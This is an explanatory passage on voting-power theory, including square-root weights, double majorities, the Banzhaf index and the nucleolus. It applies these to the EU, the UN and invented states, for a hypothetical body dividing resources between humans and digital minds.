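The formula gives 62.2% for the 25 members of 2004 and 61.6% for the 27 members of 2010. The best threshold falls as membership grows, because the yes-votes and no-votes of many independent states largely cancel out and the bell curve narrows. If all *M* members had equal populations, the formula would reduce to ½ × (1 + 1/√*M*), which gives 60% for 25 members, 55% for 100 and 50.5% for 10,000.

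The share of coalitions that can pass a proposal hardly changes as the number of members grows, because the threshold stays one standard deviation above the centre. Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated a share of 16.6% for the EU of 25, and the limit is 15.9%.

Rounding the weights can make the method less accurate in a small body. Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, gives an example with four states in which rounding the weights to three decimal places moves the best threshold from about 55% to somewhere between 65% and 70%. The rounding also doubles the average gap between weight and power. Rounding should matter much less with 193 members, but a treaty would still have to specify how to round.

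### Why the EU did not adopt it

Sweden proposed weights close to the square root before the Nice summit of 2000, mainly as a convenient way to give large states more votes, but not in full proportion to their populations. Its threshold of 71.57% was too high for states' voting power to match their weights, and few governments supported the plan. Poland argued for the Jagiellonian Compromise itself at the EU summit of June 2007 and, according to Machover, remained "virtually isolated". The summit kept the double majority.

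The large states had reason to prefer that result. Germany would have had 10.4% of the voting power under the compromise, compared with 13.4% under the draft constitution. The four largest members also wanted to be able to block a proposal together, which would have required a threshold of about 67% with square-root weights. Greece, Portugal and Belgium, with about 11 million people each, had the most to gain from the compromise, but no coalition of middle-sized members formed behind it.

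Machover, who supports the rule, also blames how hard it is to understand. People remember square roots from school and can follow how the weights are calculated, though most will wonder why anyone would take the square root of a population. Hardly anyone outside the field can follow the argument for the threshold, so Machover advises supporters to argue only for the weights and let politicians bargain over the threshold. With 27 members, any threshold between 55% and 69% makes citizens' influence almost as equal as the best threshold does.

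A world body would have less freedom to choose its threshold. With 193 members, a two-thirds threshold lies about three standard deviations above the centre of the bell curve of vote totals, where power is no longer proportional to weight. India's and China's shares of voting power would then be clearly smaller than their shares of the total weight.

### The weights for 193 states

The next table applies the rule to the UN's 193 members, again using Worldometer's 2026 populations. The square roots of their populations add up to about 832,000.

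| State | Population | Square root | Square-root weight | Weight by population | Weight under equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.48 billion | 38,400 | 4.6% | 17.9% | 0.52% |
| China | 1.41 billion | 37,600 | 4.5% | 17.1% | 0.52% |
| United States | 349 million | 18,700 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 0.52% |
| Tuvalu | 9,362 | 97 | 0.012% | 0.0001% | 0.52% |

The best threshold would be about 55.5%. If the founders copied the EU plan's 62% instead, only about 1.4% of coalitions could pass anything.

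Square-root weighting makes a decision cheaper to buy than a double majority does, but a deadlock much more expensive. Governments representing about 24% of humanity could pass a proposal, compared with 65% under the EU's two tests. Blocking one would take governments representing about 16%, whereas less than 3.4% is enough under the EU's test of states. At the $18 per inhabitant that Japan's whaling allies received, a buyer would pay about $35 billion a year for a majority and $24 billion for a blocking minority, the highest price for blocking under any formula discussed so far.

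The United States would have about a seventh of the voting share it has in the IMF, so it would like the rule even less than Germany did. India and China would object that the 27 members of the EU would together hold about 11% of the votes, more than India and China combined, with less than a sixth as many people. This happens because under the square-root rule, a population has more total weight when it is divided among several states. A state that split into four equal parts would double its total weight, and the parts could still vote together.

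By Penrose's reasoning, the EU's 27 separate electorates carry more information than a single one would, because their majorities can differ. This is reasonable if the member states decide separately. If they settle on a common position first, as they often do in international negotiations, they act as one very large state but still have the votes of 27 states.

### Coin tosses and real electorates

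The calculation treats voters as fair coins, and its result is extremely sensitive to any bias. If each of a million voters has a 51% chance of voting yes instead of 50%, the chance that one vote decides the result falls from 1 in 1,253 to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Nobody knows the exact probability before a vote, so a more realistic model treats the level of national support as uncertain. If every level from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance of being decisive is exactly 1/*N*, or one in a million. Equal influence then requires power in proportion to population, so a country with four times as many voters needs four times the power.

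The two models predict very different margins. About 33.6 million people voted in the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. If each had voted by coin toss, the average margin would have been about 4,600 votes, but the actual margin was 1.27 million.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption against data from elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. The chance of a decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N* rather than 1/√*N*. Standard power indices therefore make voters in large jurisdictions look more powerful than they are, and Gelman and colleagues concluded that weights proportional to population are "basically fair".

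Larger elections tend to be only slightly closer in percentage terms. *More on Equal Representation in Two-Tier Voting Systems* (Maaser and Napel, 2009) suggests that the evidence might justify weights proportional to population raised to the power 0.9. India would then have almost 48,000 times as many votes as Tuvalu, instead of 397 times as many under square-root weighting.

Kurth replies that European elections may be closer than American ones, since all 27 EU governments had changed at least once after an election between 1997 and 2007. This is weak evidence that votes behave like coin tosses, because a government can lose by a million votes and the square-root rule requires margins in the thousands.

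### What shared opinion does to the weights

Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, worked out the best voting weights for states whose citizens influence one another or share a common outlook. The best weights bring the council's vote as close as possible, on average, to the result of a popular vote across the whole union. If voters in different states are independent, the best weight for a state is the expected margin of its national vote, whatever produces that margin.

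In Kirsch's model of collective bias, each country has a mood toward each proposal, somewhere between total rejection and total support. Citizens vote independently, but their probability of voting yes depends on the mood. Suppose the mood produces an average margin of 4%. The margin is 40,000 people in a country of one million and 160,000 in a country of four million, so the larger country should have four times the weight. Random differences between individuals add only hundreds of votes. Weights should therefore be proportional to population unless the mood is always neutral or is weaker in larger countries. If it is weaker in larger countries, the best exponent on population can fall anywhere between one-half and one.

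In Kirsch's other model, there is no national mood, but voters like to agree with one another. The mathematics comes from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) shows that Penrose's square-root rule remains best while the pull towards agreement is weak. At a critical strength the best weight is proportional to *N*^(3/4), and above it the best weight is proportional to *N*. This model is therefore more favourable to Penrose's rule than the other, since it allows a modest amount of conformity.

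The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2006) reached a similar division by asking which weights produce the greatest expected well-being, rather than equal influence. They concluded that a state's weight should reflect how much its people as a whole can expect to gain or lose from a decision. As Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016) summarise in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, this makes square-root weights best when voters' preferences are independent, and proportional weights best when everyone in a state wants the same thing.

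Barberà and Jackson describe intermediate cases by dividing each country into blocks of people who think alike. If blocks are the same size everywhere, a country with four times the population has four times as many blocks. These blocks partly cancel each other out, so the country's expected margin only doubles, and weights should be proportional to the square root of population. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, for example because each has a few large parties or religious communities, the blocks in the larger country are four times as big. Its expected margin is also four times as large, and weights should be proportional to population. Maaser and Napel note that this second result holds whatever the threshold.

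Large countries do not obviously have more independent blocks of opinion than small ones. India may have more than Denmark, but China's state media reach far more people than Denmark's newspapers. The number of blocks probably rises with population more slowly than the square-root rule requires.

### The argument for ignoring real opinion

As with the Banzhaf index, defenders of Penrose's rule say that people drafting a constitution should ignore present patterns of opinion, not that voters actually toss coins. Kurth adds that if weights depended on past election results, people could change their country's future weight by how they voted, and old results would soon go out of date. Kurth also considers the data needed for such weights far beyond what anyone has collected for the EU.

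This reply works against a formula that gives Poland one weight and Spain another because Poles agree with each other more, but not against proportional weights, which need no election results. Proportional weights rest on the same assumption for every country, that compatriots resemble each other a little more than they resemble foreigners. Kurz and colleagues ask which differences between countries the people writing a constitution should acknowledge behind the veil of ignorance, and they do not claim that mathematics can answer. But they point out that ignoring all of these differences has an awkward consequence. If nationality were unrelated to opinion, nobody could object to redrawing constituency borders until every constituency had the same population, and the problem of weights would vanish.

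For an allocation body, that would mean about 193 districts of 43 million people each. Some would cross national borders, and India would be divided among 34 of them. States would reject the idea because they think their peoples have distinct interests, but that objection contradicts the assumption behind square-root weighting.

### Questions with more than two answers

Penrose's voters answer yes or no, but an allocation body would often choose a quantity, such as the percentage of the world's energy that humans keep. Maaser and Napel (2006), in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, tested whether the square-root rule still holds when voters choose a quantity.

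In their model, each citizen has a preferred point on a line and likes an outcome less the further it is from that point. Each delegate adopts the position of the national median voter, who has as many compatriots on one side as on the other. The body then adopts the position of the delegate at the weighted middle, where the votes on either side balance. A citizen's chance of being the national median is 1/*N*, so it falls faster with population than in Penrose's model. But the median of a large random sample is usually closer to the centre of opinion than that of a small one, so a large state's delegate is more often near the middle of the body. With the same weight, a state with four times the population has about twice the chance of holding the middle position. Doubling its weight about doubles that chance again, which gives the fourfold increase needed to offset each citizen's smaller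 chance of being the national median.

Maaser and Napel simulated each case 10 million times with weights proportional to population raised to some power between 0 and 1. They tried random sets of states as well as the EU and the US Electoral College. With 15 or more states of widely differing sizes, the best power was nearly always between 0.48 and 0.50. Square-root weights did less well when states were almost equal in size, or when there were one or two very large states and many small ones, but even in these cases they improved as states were added. Kurz, Maaser and Napel later proved in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) that square-root weights approach equal influence in this model as the number of states grows, provided that voters are independent and the threshold is 50%.

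Square-root weighting depends on both conditions. A higher threshold moves the decision away from the middle, where large states have their advantage. When Maaser and Napel raised the threshold to 70% in their 2009 simulations for the EU of 27, the best exponent on population rose to 0.62. Even with those weights, Malta had 25% less influence than it should have had, and Germany 7% less.

The independence assumption is far more fragile. The 2009 paper let the centre of opinion differ slightly from country to country. On a scale where citizens' views within each country span 100 points, the differences between national centres had a standard deviation of only a tenth of a point. This raised the best exponent from about 0.5 to 0.94. The advantage of large states depends on tiny random movements of the national median, which any real difference between countries hides. The square-root rule therefore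 still holds for questions of degree, but only if the centre of opinion is almost the same in every country.

Kurz and colleagues (2016) derive a separate rule for cases where compatriots share some part of their outlook. Each state's Shapley–Shubik index should then be proportional to its population, at any threshold from 50% up to just below unanimity. Setting weights equal to population is usually a good approximation when there are many states, but it can fail badly when there are few. If four states have populations of 42, 25, 24 and 9, with votes equal to population and a simple majority threshold, the largest state has half the power and the other three have a sixth each. Weights of 40, 25, 25 and 10 bring the shares much closer to the target, at 41.7%, 25%, 25% and 8.3%.

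### Delegates who do not follow their people

All these models, with or without the square root, assume that a delegate carries out the wishes of the people at home. Penrose calculates a citizen's power by multiplying the citizen's chance of deciding the national result by the delegate's power. If citizens cannot decide anything at home, that chance is zero, so their power is zero whatever the delegate's weight.

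The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Its *Democracy Report 2025* reports that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies, so the premise is doubtful at best for most of humanity.

The 72% includes people in many countries that V-Dem calls electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but fall short on freedom or fairness. India is one of them and accounts for about a quarter of that share. Its voters took away the ruling party's majority in 2024, so they have some influence over their government. Even without India, more than half of humanity lives under governments that V-Dem classes as autocratic.

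Square-root weighting at least limits the largest of these states. China's government would cast 4.5% of the votes, against 17% if votes followed population. Small autocracies gain vote share under the same rule, though their citizens have no more say than China's. Reducing the votes of autocracies would transfer power to people in democracies without giving citizens of autocracies any influence. Terms that bind everyone would then reflect the wishes of about a quarter of humanity.

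Democracies also fall short of the model, though much less. Kurz and colleagues mention that some social groups rarely vote and that representatives can hold views far from those of their district's median voter. A government that won office on taxes and hospitals may also have no instructions from voters about digital minds.

### Would opinion on digital minds be independent?

Nobody has data on how people would vote on resource terms, so any answer is a conjecture. Kirsch observes that a country with an influential Catholic Church may have a strong common view on abortion and none on speed limits. Questions about digital minds would probably also vary in how strongly a country's people share a view.

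People in the same country would share interests on whether to give up land or energy, because host states may gain from terms that seriously harm other states. National media and government campaigns would strengthen each country's shared outlook. Proportional weights do better than square-root weights under these conditions.

Opinion on whether a digital mind can suffer might instead follow religion, age or experience with AI systems, and those divisions cross borders. Kirsch and Langner studied the extreme case where a single mood affects every voter in the union. All large states then tend to vote the same way, and in the limit every distribution of weights performs equally well. For example, if nearly all humans wanted the largest possible human share, their delegates could agree on it under any of these formulas, and the weights would matter only for other questions.

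Square-root weighting fits best where neither national interest nor a worldwide mood sways voters, perhaps on technical matters such as how often inspectors should visit a data centre. Even there, Penrose's rule requires votes to behave almost exactly like independent coin tosses. In a country of one million coin-tossing voters, support typically differs from 50% by about a twentieth of a percentage point. A poll of 1,000 people has a typical sampling error thirty times as large, so any national leaning it could detect would be too strong for the rule.

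The founders might still choose the square root because it lies between equal votes and votes by population, which is roughly how Sweden presented it in 2000. They could defend it as a compromise between states and persons, but not as a way to give every human an equal say.

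## The formulas compared in a world of five states

Each of the bodies described so far has a different membership, so comparing their records cannot separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the membership. This section instead applies each formula to the same five invented states, which have 300 million people in total.

| State | Population | Share of people | Share of world output | Square root of population | Share under the square-root ideal |
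|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 144 million | 48.0% | 25% | 12,000 | 35.3% |
| B | 100 million | 33.3% | 8% | 10,000 | 29.4% |
| C | 36 million | 12.0% | 52% | 6,000 | 17.6% |
| D | 16 million | 5.3% | 13% | 4,000 | 11.8% |
| E | 4 million | 1.3% | 2% | 2,000 | 5.9% |

B is populous and poor, while C is small and very rich, producing 18 times as much per person as B, perhaps because digital minds do much of its work. The last column shows the share of voting power each state would need for every citizen to have equal influence if Penrose's assumptions held.

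### Who can pass a measure

Five states can form 32 coalitions, few enough to check by hand. The next table lists the minimal winning coalitions under each formula, which are those that would lose if any member left. Any coalition that contains one of these also wins.

| Formula | What a proposal needs | Smallest winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | 3 states | any three |
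| Population weights, simple majority | more than 150 million people | AB, AC, AD, BCD |
| Double majority | 3 states with at least 195 million people (65%) | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD |
| Square-root weights, 62% | 22 of 34 points | AB, ACD, BCDE |
| Output weights, 85% | 85% of output | ABC, ACD |
| Output weights, simple majority | more than 50% of output | C |

The square-root formula is easiest to work through if states A to E have 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 points. The 62% threshold is 21.08 points, and since every total is even, a proposal needs 22. Eleven coalitions reach that number. A and B are both critical in six of them (AB, ABC, ABD, ABE, ABCE and ABDE). Only A is critical in ABCD. A, C and D are critical in ACD and ACDE, and all four members are critical in BCDE. No state is critical when all five vote yes. A is therefore critical 9 times, B 7 times, C and D 3 times each, and E once. The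 total is 23, so A's Banzhaf index is 9/23, or 39.1%.

The table below gives the same count for the other formulas. Its last column shows how much of the total voting power would have to move between states to reach the square-root ideal.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | E | Smallest population able to pass a measure | Able to block alone | Power out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 56 million (18.7%) | none | 24.7% |
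| Population weights, simple majority | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 152 million (50.7%) | none | 19.6% |
| Double majority | 42.9% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 196 million (65.3%) | A | 10.1% |
| Square-root weights, 62% | 39.1% | 30.4% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 156 million (52.0%) | none | 6.1% |
| Output weights, 85% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 196 million (65.3%) | A, C | 22.8% |
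| Output weights, simple majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 36 million (12.0%) | C | 82.4% |

Population weights give B no more power than D, though B has six times as many people, because A needs only one partner and B, C and D serve equally well. E, like Luxembourg before 1973, has no power.

The 85% threshold hides a similar distortion. C has more than twice A's output, yet the two have equal power because nothing can pass without both. The formula appears to protect people as well as the double majority does, since no measure can pass without the governments of 196 million people, but this is only because A happens to be both populous and rich enough to hold a veto. C also has a veto, so the government of 12% of humanity can block anything the other 88% want.

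Under the double majority, A can block a proposal alone. C, D and E can block one together, because A and B are too few states to pass it. The example omits the EU's rule that a group blocking on population must have at least four members. With five states, a proposal backed by three has at most two opponents, so this rule would cancel the population test and give every state an equal vote.

The formulas also differ in how many of the 32 possible coalitions can pass a proposal. Sixteen can under each of the three simple majorities, 11 under square-root weighting, 9 under the double majority, and 6 under output weights with an 85% threshold.

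### Why five states cannot match the ideal

As expected, square-root weighting comes closest to its own ideal, but it still gives C 4.6 percentage points too little. To match the ideal shares of 6/17, 5/17, 3/17, 2/17 and 1/17, the numbers of coalitions in which the states are critical would have to be in the ratio 6:5:3:2:1, and no choice of weights produces that ratio.

The exact ideal is impossible under any yes-or-no rule in which extra support never defeats a proposal, including rules with two or three separate tests. Życzkowski and Słomczyński show that if there are ω winning coalitions and a state belongs to ωₓ of them, it is critical in 2ωₓ − ω. Since 2ωₓ is always even, the five counts must be all odd or all even, which 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 are not. Doubling them makes them all even, but 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 add up to 34. Five members can be critical at most 30 times between them, which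 is the total when any three can pass a measure. Larger multiples exceed that limit by more.

Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem for small voting bodies*, show that this is normal for a small body. Only 117 different weighted voting rules exist for five members, because many different sets of weights produce the same winning coalitions. Kurz and Napel tried 46,262 ways of dividing power among five members. For half of these divisions, even the best weighted rule left some member at least 4 points from its target. With ten members, the typical error fell to about 0.2 points.

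A threshold of 58% would suit this five-state world better than 62%, which Życzkowski and Słomczyński fitted to the 25 members of the EU. A proposal would then need 20 points instead of 22, and the power shares would become 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. Only 3.3% of the power would be misallocated. The largest gap would be C's, at 2.4 percentage points, and no other yes-or-no rule for five members has a smaller largest gap.

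The formula for the best threshold points the other way. Applied to these populations, it gives 75.5%. Życzkowski and Słomczyński also offer a shorter version that needs only the number of members, *M*:

q ≈ ½ + 1/√(π*M*).

This gives a threshold of 75.2% for five members. Either threshold requires 26 points, which leaves A and B with 37.5% of the voting power each, C and D with 12.5% each, and E with none. E's citizens would have no influence, although the method is meant to give all citizens equal influence.

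The formula fails with five states because their possible vote totals are too few and too widely spaced to fit the bell curve on which Słomczyński and Życzkowski based their design in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* (2007). Kurz and Napel found a milder form of the problem in the six-member Council of 1958, where the formula would have left one country 3.3 points from its square-root share, compared with 1.5 points under the best weighted rule. For the 27 members of 2011, the largest error was less than 0.02 points. An allocation body with nearly 200 members could rely on the formula, though not for a small executive board within it.

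If people in the same country share opinions, power proportional to population is the better target, which here means 48%, 33.3%, 12%, 5.3% and 1.3%. By that standard, square-root weighting with a 62% threshold misallocates 11.8% of the power, the double majority 14.7%, and population weights 18%. Population weights do worst because the simple majority gives B the same power as D.

### What happens when B splits

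Suppose B divides into four equal states, each with 25 million people and 2% of world output. Under equal votes, B's people now have four votes instead of one. Under square-root weighting, each new state has 5 points, so together they have 20 instead of 10. Their combined weight does not change under population or output formulas, because their total population and output are the same as before.

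These results all follow from one rule. If votes are proportional to population raised to the power *a*, dividing a state into *m* equal parts multiplies its total weight by *m*¹⁻ᵃ. The exponent *a* is 0 for equal votes, ½ for square-root weights and 1 for population weights. With the exponent of 0.9 that Maaser and Napel drew from election data, splitting a state into four would add only 15% to its total weight.

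Voting power can change much more than weight does. The next table assumes that the four new states always vote together and that the percentage thresholds stay the same. The double majority then needs five of the eight states.

| Formula | B's share of the weight, before and after | B's Banzhaf index, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | 20% → 50% | 20% → 78.9% |
| Population weights, simple majority | 33.3% → 33.3% | 16.7% → 16.7% |
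| Double majority | states: 20% → 50%; people: 33.3% → 33.3% | 23.8% → 50% |
| Square-root weights, 62% | 29.4% → 45.5% | 30.4% → 52.4% |
| Output weights, 85% | 8% → 8% | 12.5% → 12.5% |
| Output weights, simple majority | 8% → 8% | 0% → 0% |

By splitting into four, B gains a veto under equal votes, the double majority and square-root weighting. Under the double majority, A and the four parts of B can pass both tests by themselves, and nothing can pass without them, so C, D and E lose all their power. The population test does not prevent this manoeuvre.

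If the four parts vote separately, power can shift even where their total weight stays the same. Under population weights, their combined share of power falls from 16.7% to 10.8%, while A's share rises from 50% to 83.8%. This is because A still needs only one small partner, while its opponents now have to hold six states together instead of three.

Political scientists call this the paradox of size. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with three members that have two votes each. If a proposal needs all six votes, a member that splits in two raises its share of power from a third to a half. If it needs five, the same split cuts the share to a quarter, and if it needs four, nothing changes. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a member's Banzhaf index, but can reduce it by much more. They also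 prove that determining whether a beneficial split exists is computationally hard in general. This offers little protection against splitting here, because they give efficient methods for when the weights are not too large, and a government could estimate the power shares in other cases by random sampling.

### Secession, mergers and new settlements

States have divided and merged many times under equal votes. The United Nations list of members records that Czechoslovakia's one seat became two in 1993, and Yugoslavia's one seat has become six. The two Germanys, the two Yemens, and Tanganyika and Zanzibar each went from two seats to one when they united. Losing a vote in the General Assembly presumably did not make Germans hesitate to unite in 1990, but the Assembly could not take away their land.

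Governments pay attention to how many votes each state will get when they design a body. Before the UN was founded, Joseph Stalin demanded Assembly seats for two of the Soviet republics, and Ukraine and Byelorussia became founding members alongside the Soviet Union. The United States reserved the right to ask for three votes of its own, then announced that it would not. Time's *The Tangled Web* remarked that the number of votes in an "impotent assembly" would make no real difference. The number would make a real difference in an assembly that divided the world's energy.

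Proposals to multiply states also recur in the United States, where each state has two senators. *Seceding our way to a fairer electoral college* (2011) points out that dividing California in two would add two senators and two votes in presidential elections. According to Washingtonian's *Harvard Law Review Article Advocates Turning DC's Neighborhoods Into 127 States* (2020), an unsigned article proposed that Congress admit each neighbourhood of the capital as a state. The new states would have had 254 senators, against 100 for the existing fifty. Splitting a state also carries a risk, because its parts may not vote as the whole did. The 2011 article notes that dividing California could cost the Democrats electors.

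Economic weights remove most of the incentive to split a country for extra votes. The IMF records that Slovakia took over a share of Czechoslovakia's quota when it became independent, so the split created no extra quota votes. Every new member also receives a full set of basic votes, however, so a country that split in two would currently gain about 0.03% of all IMF votes.

The incentive reverses for mergers, because states that unite under square-root weighting lose votes. If A and B merged, their combined weight would fall by 29%, from 22,000 to about 15,600. Population weighting has no such penalty, but it can give a merged state too much power. A and D together have 160 million people, so if they merged, the new state would decide every vote alone.

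New settlements may matter more than secession for a body that governs space. Suppose a million people leave A and found a hundred settlements of 10,000 people each, in orbit or on another planet. If the body admits every settlement as a state, the settlements have 100 of the 105 votes under the equal formula. Under square-root weighting, each settlement has a weight of 100, so together they have 10,000, while A still has about 11,960. The 144 million people in A and the settlements then have 83% more weight than before, although fewer than 1% of them moved. Under population weights, their combined weight does not change.

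A founding treaty could require the parts of a divided state to share its old weight. That would remove the gain from splitting, but it would break the principle behind square-root weighting. Each quarter of B would have 2.5 points instead of the 5 that Penrose's rule prescribes, so its citizens would have roughly half the influence of people in an older state of the same size. The treaty could instead control admission, as the UN Charter does. That would stop a hundred obvious shell states, but it probably would not stop a real secession, and it should not. The UN admitted South Sudan five days after it became independent.

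### How far the results carry over

A has a veto under the double majority because this example gives it almost half of the world's people. India has less than a fifth of the real world's population, and no single state would have a veto in a body of 193. The gaps between weight and power would also be much smaller in that body, at least with a well-chosen threshold. Splitting would affect weight in the same way, because the effect depends on the exponent and not on the number of members.

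Some of the figures are also very sensitive to small shifts in population. Together, B, C and D exceed a simple majority of the population by only 2 million people. If 3 million people moved from B to A, those three states could no longer pass a measure without E, and A and E could pass one by themselves. E's power would rise from zero to 9.1%, the same as B's, although B would still have 24 times as many people as E.

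The assumption that states form no alliances matters most. Suppose that A and C, the two largest economies, host most digital minds and always vote together. Under population weights, they can then pass any measure alone. The double majority, square-root weights with a 62% threshold and output weights with an 85% threshold all become the same rule, under which A and C need either B or D to pass a measure and E has no power. B's share of the power, which ranged from 12.5% to 30.4% under these three formulas, is now 20% under each. Only equal votes would still let B, D and E, which together contain 40% of the people, pass a measure that A and C opposed.

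## When the vote divides resources

The Banzhaf index, used to compare the five states, suits decisions that have the same result for everyone, such as setting the total human share of the world's energy. It is much less informative for a state when the delegates divide that share among their own countries, because the winners can take energy from the losers and keep it for themselves.

Suppose states X, Y and Z have equal populations and one vote each, and must divide 120 units of energy by simple majority. The table starts with an equal division and shows how a majority can overturn each proposal.

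| Proposal | X | Y | Z | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 40 | |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 0 | X and Y |
| Third | 0 | 80 | 40 | Y and Z |
| Fourth | 50 | 0 | 70 | X and Z |
| Fifth, the same as the second | 60 | 60 | 0 | X and Y |

The states could keep changing the division forever, because every division gives at least one state something, and the other two can always take it and share it. The same is true of 193 states with equal votes under any threshold short of unanimity, because the other 192 can always gain by taking one state's share.

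Real legislatures rarely cycle endlessly from one proposed division to another, because their rules limit who can propose what and their members expect to need each other again. But the winners can still take everything. Under equal votes and a two-thirds threshold, the 129 smallest UN members could divide the whole human share among themselves and leave 91% of humanity with nothing.

### What a vote is worth in a division

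If no division is stable, a state can still estimate the share it might expect on average, usually with the Shapley–Shubik index. Suppose the rule changes so that a proposal needs the support of X and one other state. If the three states join a coalition in random order, X is pivotal in four of the six possible orders and Y and Z in one each. X can therefore expect two-thirds of the energy, or 80 units, and the others 20 each.

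*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015) uses the same rule to argue that X would not settle for two-thirds. X could offer Y 30 units, keep 90 and leave Z out. Z cannot form a majority without X, so it can only offer to accept less than Y, and Y must then ask for even less. This bidding continues until X has all 120 units.

That result is the *nucleolus*, a way of dividing a sum that David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. To find it, take any proposed division *x* and work out the complaint of every coalition *S*:

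complaint of *S* = what *S* could win by itself − what *x* gives the members of *S*.

Here a winning coalition could receive 120 units and a losing one nothing. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (2008) cites Schmeidler's proof that every such game has exactly one nucleolus, and calls the nucleolus "the most stable" division.

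With three equal votes, the nucleolus gives each state 40 units. Each pair of states could win 120 but receives 80, so its complaint is 40, and no division can make the largest complaint smaller. Under the 60/60/0 division, for example, X and Z together receive only 60, so their complaint is 60.

A majority would still overturn the equal division, so the nucleolus does not predict the result of any one vote. It makes more sense as an average. Zaporozhets and colleagues cite a proof that the nucleolus can equal members' expected shares when one member, chosen at random, proposes a division and the others vote on it. Over many annual budgets, X, Y and Z might each average 40 units. But an allocation body might divide some resources only once, and a state that received nothing would have no later vote in which to make up the loss.

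In *Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers and Fair Decision Making*, Le Breton, Montero and Zaporozhets (2012) calculated the nucleolus for the Council's voting rules from 1958 onwards. For the first Council, it gives France, Germany and Italy 25% each, Belgium and the Netherlands 12.5% each, and Luxembourg nothing, which is close to the Shapley–Shubik result. After the 1973 enlargement, it gives the four largest states 25% each and the other five nothing. Those five could still turn some losing coalitions into winning ones, so the usual indices give them some power.

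Le Breton and colleagues then looked at what each citizen could expect to receive and searched for fairer weights for the earlier stages of the Union, within a limited set of rules. They concluded that Germany should have had more weight than France, Italy and the United Kingdom, although the treaties at the time gave all four the same number of votes.

When a vote divides resources, each state's share is split among all its people, so giving everyone an equal expected share requires a different rule from Penrose's square-root rule. If state *i* expects a share *xᵢ* and has *Nᵢ* people, each person can expect *xᵢ*/*Nᵢ*, which is equal across states only if *xᵢ* is proportional to population. In 1958, Germany had about 200 times Luxembourg's population. Penrose's rule would have given Germany about 14 times Luxembourg's voting power, while equal shares per person would have required an expected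 share about 200 times Luxembourg's.

Kurz and colleagues report that Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano also arrived at proportionality to population in 2007, for a committee that bargains until everyone agrees. Square-root weighting also requires independent opinions, which are least likely when a vote divides resources, because almost everyone wants more for their own country.

Votes in proportion to population do not always produce shares in proportion to population. *The nucleolus of large majority games* (Kurz, Napel and Nohn, 2013) examines when the nucleolus, a game-theoretic solution for dividing resources among members, matches their voting weights. The difference between the two disappears as every member's share of the votes becomes small. Square-root weights come fairly close to this condition in a body of 193, because India, the largest member, has only 4.6% of the votes.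 If resources followed those weights, each Tuvaluan could expect 397 times as much as each Indian.

In a small body, the gap can be enormous. The next table gives the nucleolus for the five invented states of the previous section.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people, for comparison | 48.0% | 33.3% | 12.0% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Equal votes, simple majority | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
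| Population weights, simple majority | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Double majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square-root weights, 62% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Output weights, 85% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Output weights, simple majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under the double majority, A had 42.9% of the power over yes-or-no decisions, but when the vote divides resources, A receives all of them. It is the only state that every winning coalition needs, so the others must bid against each other for its support. *The power of the largest player* (2018) gives the general rule that members with a veto share everything equally and members without one receive nothing.

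This probably exaggerates what a veto is worth. The United States is the only country that can veto IMF quota changes on its own, so by the same reasoning it would hold all the quotas. States without a veto can refuse to bid against each other. In the five-state world, B, C, D and E could agree to reject any division that gave them too little, and A could not pass anything without some of their votes.

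Some evidence suggests that voting power brings in money. Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén found in 2004 that power explained much more of how EU spending was divided among member states than need did. Zaporozhets and colleagues extended the data to 1976–2012 and measured need by each country's share of farm production and its relative income. When they used the nucleolus to measure power, the estimated effect of power was smaller than in the earlier studies. Even that effect may not come from majority votes in the Council, because the Commission and the Parliament also shape the budget, and governments have set its long-term limits unanimously.

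### Votes in proportion to stakes

Equal shares per person are fair only if people have similar needs and claims. A plan to flood a valley matters far more to those who live there than to anyone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to that person's *stake*, meaning how differently the options would affect the person's interests. Strong feelings alone do not increase a stake. Their main argument runs as follows:

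1. People who share institutions owe equal consideration to one another's interests.
2. Equal votes provide this when everyone has about the same amount at stake, as in a general election.
3. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes allow many people with little at stake to overrule a few who could lose a great deal.
4. Equal consideration then requires more votes for those with more at stake.

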